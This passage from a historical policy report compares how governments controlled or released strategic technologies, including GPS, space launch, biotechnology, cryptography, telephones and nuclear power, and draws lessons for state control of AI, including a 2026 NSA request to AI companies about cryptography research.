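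The US military had too few of its own receivers in the Gulf War of 1990–91, so it bought thousands of civilian ones and stopped degrading the civilian signal. The government then paid for Coast Guard stations that broadcast corrections to ships, while also paying to degrade the signal.

Commercial demand also grew faster than anyone had predicted, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* reported in the mid-1990s. RAND's *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, a study for the White House, examined whether the government should charge users. Scott Pace, a co-author, warned that users in Europe and Japan were reluctant to rely on GPS and might support competing systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*. He wanted a formal guarantee of civilian access.

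President Bill Clinton promised in March 1996 to end Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, within ten years. Congress then required the Defense Department to provide the civilian service worldwide without direct user fees. Clinton ended the degradation on May 1, 2000, nearly six years early. By then GPS had more than four million users and an $8 billion market, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000).

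By this time the armed forces had another way to protect themselves. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that they had shown they could deny the signal in a single region, and that the defense secretary had recommended ending the degradation. In 2007 the government decided to order its next generation of satellites without the degradation feature, which made the 2000 decision permanent, according to the official page *Selective Availability*.

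### Why GPS was never privatized

The US government has never sold GPS, though lists of privatized technologies sometimes include it. Congress requires the secretary of defense by law to sustain and operate the system for both military and civilian purposes. Companies build the satellites under contract. The government also opened the market for products that use the signal, so companies make receivers and sell maps, apps and services.

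GPS cost around $10 billion to develop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and taxpayers still pay to run it. American users have gained more than $1.4 trillion from it, by a 2019 estimate quoted in Weeden (2025). A private owner of the satellites could have collected very little of that, because the operator of an open signal cannot tell who is using it and so cannot bill them. Serving an extra user costs nothing, and the armed forces needed the satellites anyway, so it was easy to give the civilian service away.

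European governments planned Galileo because they wanted a satellite navigation system that the US military did not control. They expected private investors to pay about two-thirds of the deployment cost, then estimated at €2.1 billion. The investors would run Galileo for 20 years and sell premium services.

In 2005 the two groups bidding for the Galileo contract merged, leaving the European Union with only one bidder. The merged group's eight companies disagreed over how to divide the work. They were also unwilling to risk their money on sales forecasts when GPS was free and, since 2000, about ten times as accurate as before. In June 2007 EU transport ministers ended the negotiations. Later that year they agreed to finish Galileo with €3.4 billion of public money, some of it from unspent farm subsidies.

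Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, began providing services in December 2016. The EU owns it, offers an open signal for free, and reserves an encrypted service for governments. The companies that had hoped to run the system built much of it as contractors. The project moved toward state ownership, but this was not a takeover, because the companies did not yet own anything the EU could take.

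### The Shuttle and the rocket makers

American companies built rockets from the start of the space age, but until the 1980s the government bought nearly all of them and ran the launches. Even COMSAT had to buy its launches from NASA. The Space Shuttle, which first flew in April 1981, was supposed to replace almost all other American rockets. NASA planned to carry military, scientific and commercial satellites on it. It charged commercial customers much less than the flights cost, so private rocket companies could not match its prices.

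The Shuttle nearly became the only American launcher, but air force leaders did not want to depend on a single vehicle. In 1985 they won permission, over NASA's objections, to buy ten large rockets as a backup.

Congress had meanwhile made private launches easier. Space Services, a Texas company, had needed permission from several federal agencies to launch a small rocket in 1982, and none of them was in charge. The Commercial Space Launch Act of October 1984 made the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing and encouraged agencies to let companies use government launch sites. Hardly any companies could use the law while NASA was still selling subsidized flights.

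The Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA did not fly another Shuttle for 32 months, and a Titan and a Delta rocket also failed that spring, which left the country with few ways to reach orbit. In August Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching commercial satellites. Air force orders for new rockets kept the rocket makers' production lines open, and these companies could now also sell launches to private customers.

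The change delayed GPS, because the air force had designed its operational satellites to fly on the Shuttle and had to move them to a new rocket, the Delta II. The first of these satellites reached orbit in February 1989, too late for the system to meet the date Reagan had promised after the Korean disaster. That August, McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the Delta, carried out the first licensed commercial launch to orbit, carrying a British television satellite.

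The government kept the main launch sites, the licensing system and strict controls on exporting rocket technology. Since 1988 it has also shared the financial risk of accidents. A launch company must insure itself against claims up to a set amount, and the government may cover losses above that amount, up to a limit.

### How NASA paid for SpaceX's rocket

By the early 2000s NASA planned to retire the Shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. Under its usual development contracts, it reimbursed a company's costs and added a fee, so contractors could profit from delays. In 2006 NASA instead offered companies fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones, such as a design review or a test flight, and expected them to raise the rest of the money themselves.

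NASA chose two companies, Rocketplane Kistler and SpaceX. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, and NASA dropped it in 2007 after paying it $32 million. Orbital Sciences replaced it in 2008. SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002, had not yet reached orbit when NASA chose it. NASA eventually paid SpaceX $396 million under the agreement.

SpaceX's first three launches failed, and it was close to running out of money when the fourth succeeded in September 2008. That December NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights. As with the early chips, the government placed a large order before there was much of a private market.

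The method seems to have saved a lot of money. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing the first version of its Falcon 9 rocket, while NASA estimated that the same work would have cost $1.7 billion to $4 billion under its own approaches. SpaceX kept ownership of the design and could sell flights to anyone.

Falcon 9 is also much cheaper than the Shuttle was. The Shuttle program cost an average of about $1.5 billion per flight in 2010 dollars. Each flight could carry roughly 27,500 kilograms, so the cost was about $55,000 per kilogram. In 2024, SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for about $70 million, or about $4,000 per kilogram for the 17,500 or so kilograms the rocket can carry when its first stage is recovered. This comparison somewhat overstates Falcon 9's advantage, because the Shuttle also carried astronauts on every flight.

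SpaceX began reusing its first stages in 2017. The table shows how many times its Falcon rockets flew in selected years, ending with 2025, the last full year.

| Year | Falcon launches |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 2 |
| 2015 | 7 |
| 2018 | 21 |
| 2020 | 26 |
| 2022 | 61 |
| 2023 | 96 |
| 2024 | 134 |
| 2025 | 165 |

### The government as a dependent customer

The government came to depend on SpaceX because the alternatives disappeared or arrived late. Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their launch businesses in 2006 as United Launch Alliance, which then carried out almost all military launches. One of its two main rockets used a Russian engine, which became a political problem after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The replacement rocket did not fly until 2024. SpaceX sued the air force for the right to compete, and in 2015 it won approval to launch military satellites.

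Carrying astronauts was an even bigger problem, because after the last Shuttle flight in 2011 NASA had to buy seats from Russia. In 2014 it hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry crews so that it would have a backup. SpaceX carried its first crew in May 2020. Boeing's capsule carried its first crew in 2024 but developed faults, and NASA brought the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule the following year.

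SpaceX depends less on the government. About two-thirds of its launches in 2024 carried satellites for its own internet service, Starlink. *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* finds that states similarly rely on companies for advanced commercial technology in its case studies of other strategic technologies.

A public quarrel between President Trump and Elon Musk in June 2025 showed how much the government had come to depend on SpaceX. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the capsule that carried NASA's crews, then withdrew the threat within hours. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, urged the president to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act. Trump did not, and officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts reportedly concluded that the government could not do without most of them.

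The government has responded by paying for competitors. In April 2025 it divided 54 future military launches among three companies. SpaceX got 28, worth $5.9 billion, United Launch Alliance got 19, and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin got 7. This is the old second-source policy from the chip industry, although second suppliers are much harder to find for rockets than for chips.

### What drove the openings

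Civilian demand mattered in all three cases. Businesses wanted to join the internet, millions of people owned GPS receivers, and satellite companies wanted cheap, reliable launches. But demand cannot explain who ended up as the owner, because GPS was at least as popular as the other two and the government kept it. Whether an owner could charge users is a better explanation. Internet providers and launch companies can refuse service to customers who don't pay, but the operator of an open navigation signal can't. Galileo's investors were unwilling to bet that enough people would pay for a better signal.

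Cost did more to push the government out of space launch than out of the internet or GPS. Every Shuttle flight for a commercial customer lost money, whereas civilian use of GPS added almost nothing to what the armed forces already spent on it. ARPANET was cheap, and ARPA wanted to give it up for legal reasons. The NSF's backbone, however, needed more investment as traffic grew, and commercial customers could help pay for it.

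The Korean disaster sped up a public commitment to something engineers had already planned. The most useful change, the end of the degraded GPS signal, came almost 17 years later for other reasons. Challenger affected policy more directly, changing it within seven months. The 1984 launch law had already made a private industry legally possible, but without the accident NASA might have kept undercutting it for years.

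The military could protect its own use of the internet and GPS before either was fully opened to others. The Defense Department had its own network 12 years before the NSF closed its backbone, and it could jam GPS in a single region before it stopped degrading the signal everywhere. Without that protection, the government probably would not have opened them so fully. The armed forces have no separate launch system and use the same rockets as everyone else. They accepted this after losing access to orbit in 1986, and it has left them exposed to one company's decisions.

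All three technologies would count as state-controlled at their origin rather than as takeovers. Their history suggests that a government-led AI project may not stay under state control, particularly if officials can keep a secure version for themselves and companies can make money from the rest. That separation could be harder with AI. Officials can put a model on a closed military network, as they did with MILNET's computers, but an adversary could still use a public model with much the same abilities.

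## Rules instead of ownership: biotechnology and cryptography

Biotechnology and cryptography both depend on knowledge that can be used to do harm. The same laboratory method can help make a vaccine or a weapon, and strong encryption protects spies as well as banks. The US government tried to control this knowledge through research grants, licenses, secrecy orders and export rules, rather than by owning either industry. This worked fairly well in biology, where officials could restrict access to dangerous microbes and withhold grants. In cryptography, the government started with almost all of the country's expertise but had lost control of the field by 2000.

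### Biology after the weapons program

The United States developed and tested biological weapons for nearly 30 years. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the program, ordered the destruction of the stockpile and limited future work to defense. The armed forces already had nuclear weapons and had little use for biological ones, which are hard to aim and which much poorer countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or possessing such weapons but has no inspection system.

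The government therefore had no weapons industry to protect when genetic engineering began. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to join pieces of DNA from different sources and copy them in bacteria. Some biologists worried that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 a group of them called for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments.

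In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, California, to agree on rules for resuming experiments with recombinant DNA. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Weapons were not on the agenda. According to *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, the researchers hoped to persuade Congress that it did not need to legislate.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. They applied only to research with NIH funding, so a company spending its own money could legally ignore them. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory within its limits, the first American law on recombinant DNA research. Congress considered 16 bills the following year and passed none, partly because researchers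 lobbied against them and withdrew some of their earlier warnings. No serious accident followed, either because the precautions worked or because the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared, and the NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines.

### Private ownership and the 1986 framework

In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that the genetic engineer Ananda Chakrabarty could patent a bacterium designed to break down crude oil. Later that year the Bayh-Dole Act let universities and small businesses own inventions they made with federal money. The government kept a royalty-free license for its own use, much as the OSRD did with its wartime contractors. The number of biotechnology patents granted each year rose from 1,831 in 1982 to 4,864 in 1993. The ruling and the act encouraged private inventors to enter a new field, whereas the Manhattan Project had used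 patents to keep them out of one.

In 1986 the White House published a framework that divided the regulation of biotechnology among three existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate drugs and most food, the Department of Agriculture crops and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and some microbes. Regulators were supposed to judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, so a drug made by altered bacteria needed much the same approval as any other drug. No agency owned the essential materials of biotechnology the way the Atomic Energy Commission had owned those of nuclear energy.

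The government competed with Celera, a private company, without trying to take it over. The biologist Craig Venter and an instrument maker set up Celera in the late 1990s to sequence the human genome. They planned to sell early access to the data and patent some of the genes. The publicly funded Human Genome Project was already releasing its data for free, under principles its scientists had adopted in 1996. Both groups announced a first draft in June 2000, and the public project made the genome available to everyone.

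### Dangerous pathogens and risky experiments

Strict rules on dangerous microbes came later. After an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail order in 1995, Congress ordered controls on the transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. In the fall of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news offices and two senators, killing five people and injuring 17. New laws then barred certain people from possessing select agents and required laboratories to register. These rules also apply to private laboratories, whoever funds their work.

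The FBI later concluded that the anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the government's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, who died before any trial. Congress had tightened the rules for civilian biologists after a crime that, if the FBI was right, was committed by someone in the government's own program.

Experiments and their results have been harder to control. In 2011 two research teams with federal funding identified mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. A federal advisory board unanimously opposed publishing the papers, but scientists objected, and in March 2012 the board accepted revised versions. That year the government began reviewing federally funded research on 15 agents if it involved any of seven types of experiment. In 2014 it paused funding for some work that might make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced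 the pause with case-by-case review.

Also in 2017, the biotechnology company Tonix announced the synthesis of horsepox, a close relative of the smallpox virus. Researchers at a Canadian university had done the work with the company's money, so American funding rules did not apply. They had bought the DNA in pieces from a commercial supplier. This points to a weakness in the select agent rules, because a laboratory that can order a virus's DNA may not need a sample of the virus.

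Since 2010 the government has asked, but not required, DNA suppliers to check their orders and customers. In 2024 the Biden administration decided that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that did these checks. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. He also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, until officials had written new rules. The order also called for a plan to cover privately funded research, which had been outside the NIH guidelines since 1976, and for new legislation if existing powers were too weak.

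### How the NSA lost its monopoly

Until the 1970s nearly all expert American cryptographers worked for the government, many of them at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects official ones. As businesses began to use computers, they needed encryption too. The National Bureau of Standards asked for a design that companies and civilian agencies could share, and IBM submitted one. At the NSA's insistence, IBM cut the key by more than half, to 56 bits, and changed part of the cipher's internal workings. The bureau adopted the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

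Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a key short enough for its computers to find by trying every value. They also distrusted the internal changes, which turned out to protect DES against an attack that academics did not discover until around 1990. The short key was the real weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

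A discovery made outside the NSA did more to weaken its monopoly. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate safely. In the new system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key secret for decrypting it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon produced a practical version, RSA. Its security depends on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

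British government cryptographers had discovered the main ideas a few years earlier. Their agency kept the ideas secret until 1997, but outsiders still found them independently.

In 1977 the NSA told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that federal law gave it exclusive control of cryptographic research. When an NSF official disputed this, the NSA offered to review grant proposals instead. The NSF agreed but warned that the findings the NSA feared most tended to come unexpectedly from theoretical computer science, so a reviewer could not spot them in advance. That summer an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at its next conference might break federal rules. The conference went ahead, and several universities supported their professors.

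The NSA then turned to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which allows the government to classify a patent application that threatens national security. In 1978 it used the act to impose secrecy orders on George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, an independent inventor. Both orders caused a public outcry, and officials withdrew them. The following year the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, called for cryptographic research to be secret from the start, as atomic weapons data was under the Atomic Energy Act, but scientists rejected this too.

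Researchers did accept a voluntary system for sending papers to the NSA before publication. Many sent papers, and *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the agency suggested changes to fewer than 10 percent of them. When the NSA later demanded that Xerox suppress a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, the company complied, but a copy reached the internet through one of the paper's reviewers, and the NSA withdrew its demand.

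### The Clipper chip and export controls

By the 1990s the government had accepted that the public would use strong encryption, but it still wanted a way to read messages. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an NSA cipher stronger than DES. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

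Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone wanted it. All but two of the 320 public comments were negative. Manufacturers doubted that foreign customers would buy telephones that the US government could tap. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a way around the tap in 1994. Each chip sent a block of data that investigators needed, and the receiving chip checked it with a 16-bit code. Because the code had only 65,536 possible values, a user could try random blocks until one passed. That block would be useless to investigators. The Department of Justice agreed to buy 9,000 Clipper devices to start the market, but other customers bought fewer than 8,000. In 1996 the administration proposed leaving the keys with private third parties, and that plan also failed.

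The export controls lasted longer. Companies could sell strong encryption inside the United States, but the government treated it as a weapon and usually let them export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. DES has about 65,000 times as many possible keys. Many companies made only one version of a product, so Americans often got the weak version too. Foreign customers had alternatives, since an industry count in the early 1990s found 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it.

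The government relaxed the rules in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's controls on dual-use goods. It also allowed exports with 56-bit keys if companies promised to build in a way for investigators to recover the keys, a condition it dropped in 1998. From January 2000 companies could export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Pressure came from the courts as well as from industry and Congress. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who argued that the controls on publishing encryption code violated free speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

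### Why control of knowledge gave way

The NSA had been able to keep cryptography secret because it employed most of the experts. Once universities were training their own cryptographers, a few people with ordinary computers could make important discoveries. They needed no rare material that the government could ration, and once an idea was published, nobody could make it secret again. Unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, many of these researchers had never worked for the government or agreed to secrecy. Businesses then came to depend on encryption, so weakening it also hurt American banks and software companies.

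Biologists have remained easier to regulate because they need physical samples and many depend on federal grants. Both constraints weaken as DNA synthesis improves and private funders pay for more of the research.

Governments continued their own secret programs after losing control of civilian work. The NSA went on breaking codes, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed it spending about $250 million a year on a program that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products. In biology, the United States gave up its offensive weapons, but a Senate investigation found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's orders. In 2001 the New York Times revealed several secret biodefense projects, including a small germ plant that the government had built from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could build one. The Soviet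 Union ran a huge secret weapons program after ratifying the 1972 convention. A private civilian industry is therefore weak evidence that a government has stopped developing the technology itself.

### The NSA's request to AI companies

In 2026 the NSA again tried to restrict cryptographic research outside the government, this time at AI companies. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

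The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted any further research limited to a small team working closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026). Two unnamed sources cited in a Reuters story carried by Geo News (2026) said that Google had paused as well, and one of them said that Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied.

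On December 2 the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should also resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's notice, which referred to recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Officials said there was no immediate threat, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

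In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In a podcast released the next day, Sam Altman sounded more comfortable with government control, saying that officials were right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

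The NSA is considering broader restrictions. According to Geo News, these include security clearances for sensitive research, giving the agency a first look at important findings, and limits on what customers can do with commercial models. It is unclear whether these would be binding or who would enforce them. Clearances would be especially awkward for companies that employ foreign researchers. The security expert Christopher Soghoian calls the effort nationalization and expects it to fail because foreign companies could do the same research.

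No company has changed owners, and a request to pause is not a takeover. But if the NSA could decide who does this research and who sees the results, it would have the final say over one line of private work, which is a narrow takeover by the definition used here. Officials may also have more influence over AI models in general than they admit. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, the voluntary arrangement of June 2026 gives companies less freedom than its terms suggest.

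The NSA is in a better position than it was in 1978. It can reach much of the leading research through three American companies instead of dozens of universities, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, whereas academics wanted to publish. But the advantage may not last long. One of Reuters's sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers are working on the same problems at full speed, another month's pause could use up most of that lead.

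## The same technology under different owners: telephones and nuclear power across countries

Most of the cases so far are American, so it is hard to separate the effects of a technology from those of American politics. Telephones and nuclear reactors make this easier because many countries adopted both, using similar equipment. Where ownership differed between countries, the technology is unlikely to be the main reason.

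### Telephones and the post office

In most countries the post office ran the telephone network from the start or soon took it over. Governments already had a monopoly on mail, many had extended it to telegrams, and telephone calls competed with both. Germany's post office ran telephones from 1877, so it had no private company to take over. France licensed private companies at first and nationalized the telephone network in 1889. Sweden's state telegraph agency bought its main private competitor in 1918.

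Britain's takeover is the best documented. The state took over the private telegraph companies on January 28, 1870, according to BT Group Archives' *Post Office and British Telecommunications Public Corporations*. When companies began selling telephone service about ten years later, the Post Office went to court. In December 1880 it won a ruling that a telephone was legally a telegraph and a conversation was a telegram. Telephone companies therefore needed a license from the Post Office, and licenses were limited to 31 years. The ruling gave the state a large say over the new industry without requiring it to buy anything.

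The Post Office bought the long-distance lines of the largest company, National Telephone, in 1896. It took over the rest on January 1, 1912, just after the licenses ran out. It paid about £12.5 million, according to *A History of the British Post Office (BPO)*. Only Hull kept its municipal system.

Defense had little to do with any of this. EBSCO's article on the British takeover finds no great enthusiasm for state ownership by the early twentieth century. But National Telephone's service had a poor reputation, and many people thought an efficient national network had to be a monopoly. If they were right, the choice was between a public monopoly and a private one that was already unpopular.

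By 1913 the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), a history of the American telephone system in the First World War. Canada had both public and private systems. Manitoba nationalized its telephones in 1907, while the private company Bell Canada kept its systems in Ontario and Quebec.

### The Bell System's bargain

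Congress came close to public ownership of the telegraph several times. In 1866 it gave the government a five-year option to buy the telegraph companies at an appraised price, but the government never used the option. Members introduced more than 70 bills for a postal telegraph over the following decades. Committees supported the idea 16 times, but no bill became law.

AT&T's Bell System had a telephone monopoly until its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Competitors then entered, and by 1902 more than half of towns with over 5,000 people had at least two telephone companies. AT&T's share of telephones had fallen to about half by 1907. That year its bankers brought in a new president, Theodore Vail, who began buying competitors or agreeing with them to divide territory.

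Vail wanted a single national system in which any subscriber could call any other. In return for a monopoly, AT&T would accept rate regulation by public commissions, which it had long opposed. But the Department of Justice was worried about AT&T's mergers. In December 1913 the company settled with the department in the Kingsbury Commitment, promising to stop buying direct competitors, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines.

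Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted the government to own the telegraph and telephone networks. In a 1914 report, reprinted in Kittross's *Documents in American Telecommunications Policy* (1977), his department complained that the United States "alone of the leading nations" had left them to private enterprise. It also warned that buying them would cost more the longer the government waited. President Woodrow Wilson was less keen, and had written that regulation was usually better than government ownership.

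The United States settled on regulating private telephone companies. By 1919 commissions in 45 states were setting telephone rates, and from 1934 the FCC regulated interstate service. By then AT&T ran about 80 percent of the country's telephones. Regulators allowed it a fair return on its investment, and in exchange it had to serve the public at approved prices. High long-distance rates helped keep local service cheap.

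This arrangement became harder to maintain once competitors could build long-distance links with microwave radio. In 1969 the FCC allowed one of them, MCI, to offer private lines to businesses. In 1974 the Department of Justice sued AT&T, the world's largest telephone company, for using its control of local networks to obstruct competitors. The government never owned AT&T, but in a 1982 settlement the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, factories and Bell Laboratories, and could now enter the computer business, which the 1956 decree had closed to it.

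### The federal takeover of the wires

The government did run the telephones for one year. A congressional resolution of July 16, 1918 authorized the president to take control of any telephone, telegraph, cable or radio system during the war if national security required it. The House had passed it 222 to 4, after its committee heard only three witnesses, Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy. All three favored public ownership and warned of spies and a strike by telegraph workers.

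Wilson had assured Congress he would use the power only if there was a telegraph strike. The union had already called off its strike, but Wilson took over every telephone and telegraph system anyway, six days after signing the resolution. Wilson's *A Proclamation* (1918) put Burleson in charge from midnight on July 31 and left the companies' managers in place. The government added the undersea cables on November 2, nine days before the armistice, which made critics suspect the war was an excuse.

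The resolution promised just compensation, in an amount set by the president. Owners who thought it too low would receive 75 percent and could sue for the rest. AT&T had no need to sue, because in October Burleson agreed to maintain its dividend of eight dollars a share, pay its taxes, set aside a generous 5.72 percent for depreciation and cover its losses. The agreement preserved roughly AT&T's usual income and shifted the risk to the government.

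The Post Office had nobody who could run a national telephone network, so Burleson relied heavily on Vail. From January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives managed the system. But Burleson still had the final say. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its operations with Western Union's, he removed its officers and directors from control. The episode counts as a takeover by the definition used here, though the government treated the largest company very well.

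Telephone customers did less well. In August 1918 Burleson introduced installation fees of $5 to $15, officially to save scarce labor and materials. He cut the fee to $3.50 after the armistice. Long-distance rates rose 20 percent in January 1919, and local increases followed. Altogether the increases were worth about $50 million. State regulators won injunctions against some of them in ten states, but the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the federal government in *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919).

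The system still lost money. The government owed AT&T about $13 million, and the company forgave $4 million of that. Purple Motes' *Government takeover of all telephone systems* puts the final payment at $9.2 million, equal to 13 percent of the Bell System's other income in 1919.

By then few people wanted government control to continue. Supporters had promised lower rates but had not delivered them, and the congressman who had sponsored the resolution now apologized for it. Telephone workers had struck across New England in April and found the government a tougher employer than AT&T. State regulators wanted their powers back, and the companies wanted their property. Congress passed a law to end the takeover, and the government returned the wires to their owners at midnight on July 31, 1919.

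Janson and Yoo conclude that governments have trouble running industries that change quickly and need a lot of capital. AT&T did need capital, about $150 for each new telephone, but European post offices faced the same problem and kept their telephones for most of the century. Inflation probably did more to make the takeover unpopular. AT&T's vice president told Congress that wages had risen by about half and the price of copper had doubled by 1917, so private managers would have wanted higher rates too. Congress had also never agreed to a permanent takeover, and the resolution would have expired once a peace treaty took effect.

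The takeover strengthened AT&T. Burleson, who thought competition was wasteful, told the companies to merge where they could and approved 34 mergers. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if federal regulators approved them, much as he had recommended. Public ownership of the telephones never again had serious support in Congress.

### The sale of the state telephone companies

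Britain, Japan and Germany all began selling their telephone companies between 1984 and 1996, but they kept very different amounts of control. Britain separated British Telecom (BT) from the Post Office in 1981 and licensed a competitor, Mercury, in 1982. BT needed to modernize its network, but its borrowing counted as government borrowing, which ministers wanted to reduce. Janson and Yoo's point about capital fits this case better than it fits the 1919 case.

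In November 1984 the British government offered 3,012 million BT shares, just over half the company, at 130 pence each, or about £3.9 billion in total, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). It sold nearly all the rest in 1991 and 1993, and British buyers paid 410 pence a share in the last sale, according to BT. The government also kept a special share, with a face value of one pound, which meant BT needed its consent to change the company's articles of association. This was meant to prevent a hostile foreign takeover. The government gave up the special share in 1997, according to Tech Monitor.

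Japan turned its state telephone corporation into a company, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), in April 1985. The government sold 1.95 million shares between October 1986 and February 1987, when NTT was listed on the stock market, and another 3.45 million by October 1988, according to NTT. Together, these shares made up about 35 percent of the company.

The Japanese state kept much more power than the British one. The 2005 version of the *Act on Nippon Telegraph and Telephone Corporation*, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, required the government to own more than a third of NTT and limited foreigners to a third of the votes. A minister had to approve the company's directors and its annual business plan. Parliament has since relaxed some of these rules, but the finance minister still holds 35.28 percent of the shares, according to The Shashi's *NTT*.

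Germany turned its telephone service into a company, Deutsche Telekom, in 1995 and first sold shares to the public in November 1996. On September 30, 2026, the federal government held 14.22 percent and the state bank KfW another 14.37 percent, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Shareholder structure*. For years a stake of about this size gave the state control, because so few other shareholders voted. Attendance at shareholders' meetings then rose, and since 2016 the state has not had a majority there and so no longer controls the company, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Related-party disclosures*.

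### Who owns nuclear reactors

Ownership of civil nuclear power varies just as much. In the table, "at first" refers to the early decades of each country's industry.

| Country | Electricity industry before nuclear power | Reactor owners at first | Reactor owners in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | State company, EDF | EDF and the state atomic energy agency | EDF, wholly state-owned |
| Britain | State | State electricity boards and the state atomic energy agency | EDF, with a 20 percent share for the private company Centrica |
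| Germany | Companies with private, municipal and regional owners | Mostly the same companies | No reactors operating |
| Japan | Private regional companies | Mostly the same companies | Mostly private, but the state controls Tokyo's utility |
| Sweden | State, municipal and private | State, municipal and private | Mainly the state company Vattenfall, Uniper and Finland's Fortum |
| Canada | Mostly provincial governments | Provincial utilities and a federal company | Provincial utilities, one of which leases a plant to a private operator |
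| United States | Mostly private | Mostly private | Mostly private, with some public owners |
| Russia | Soviet state | Soviet state | State corporation Rosatom |
| China | State | State companies, with a private Hong Kong partner in one early plant | State companies, with small private stakes in some plants |

Reactors mostly went to whoever already owned the electricity industry. A power reactor is expensive and mainly produces electricity, so it made sense to give it to organizations that already had customers and transmission lines. France nationalized electricity in 1946 and Britain in 1948, before either had a nuclear power station, so neither had to take reactors from private owners later. The United States left most of its electricity companies in private hands and in 1954 allowed them to own reactors, though the federal Tennessee Valley Authority owns seven reactors under the same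 national laws.

Nuclear weapons also fit much of the pattern, though the electricity industry fits more of the nine countries in the table. Four of the five countries with nuclear weapons started with state-owned reactors, and only one of the four without them relied almost entirely on public owners. The exceptions are the United States, which had a huge weapons program but private power reactors, and Canada, which had public reactors but no weapons of its own. Weapons also influenced some early designs, such as Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956 mainly to make plutonium, although it also supplied electricity. Nine countries are too few to separate the two explanations completely.

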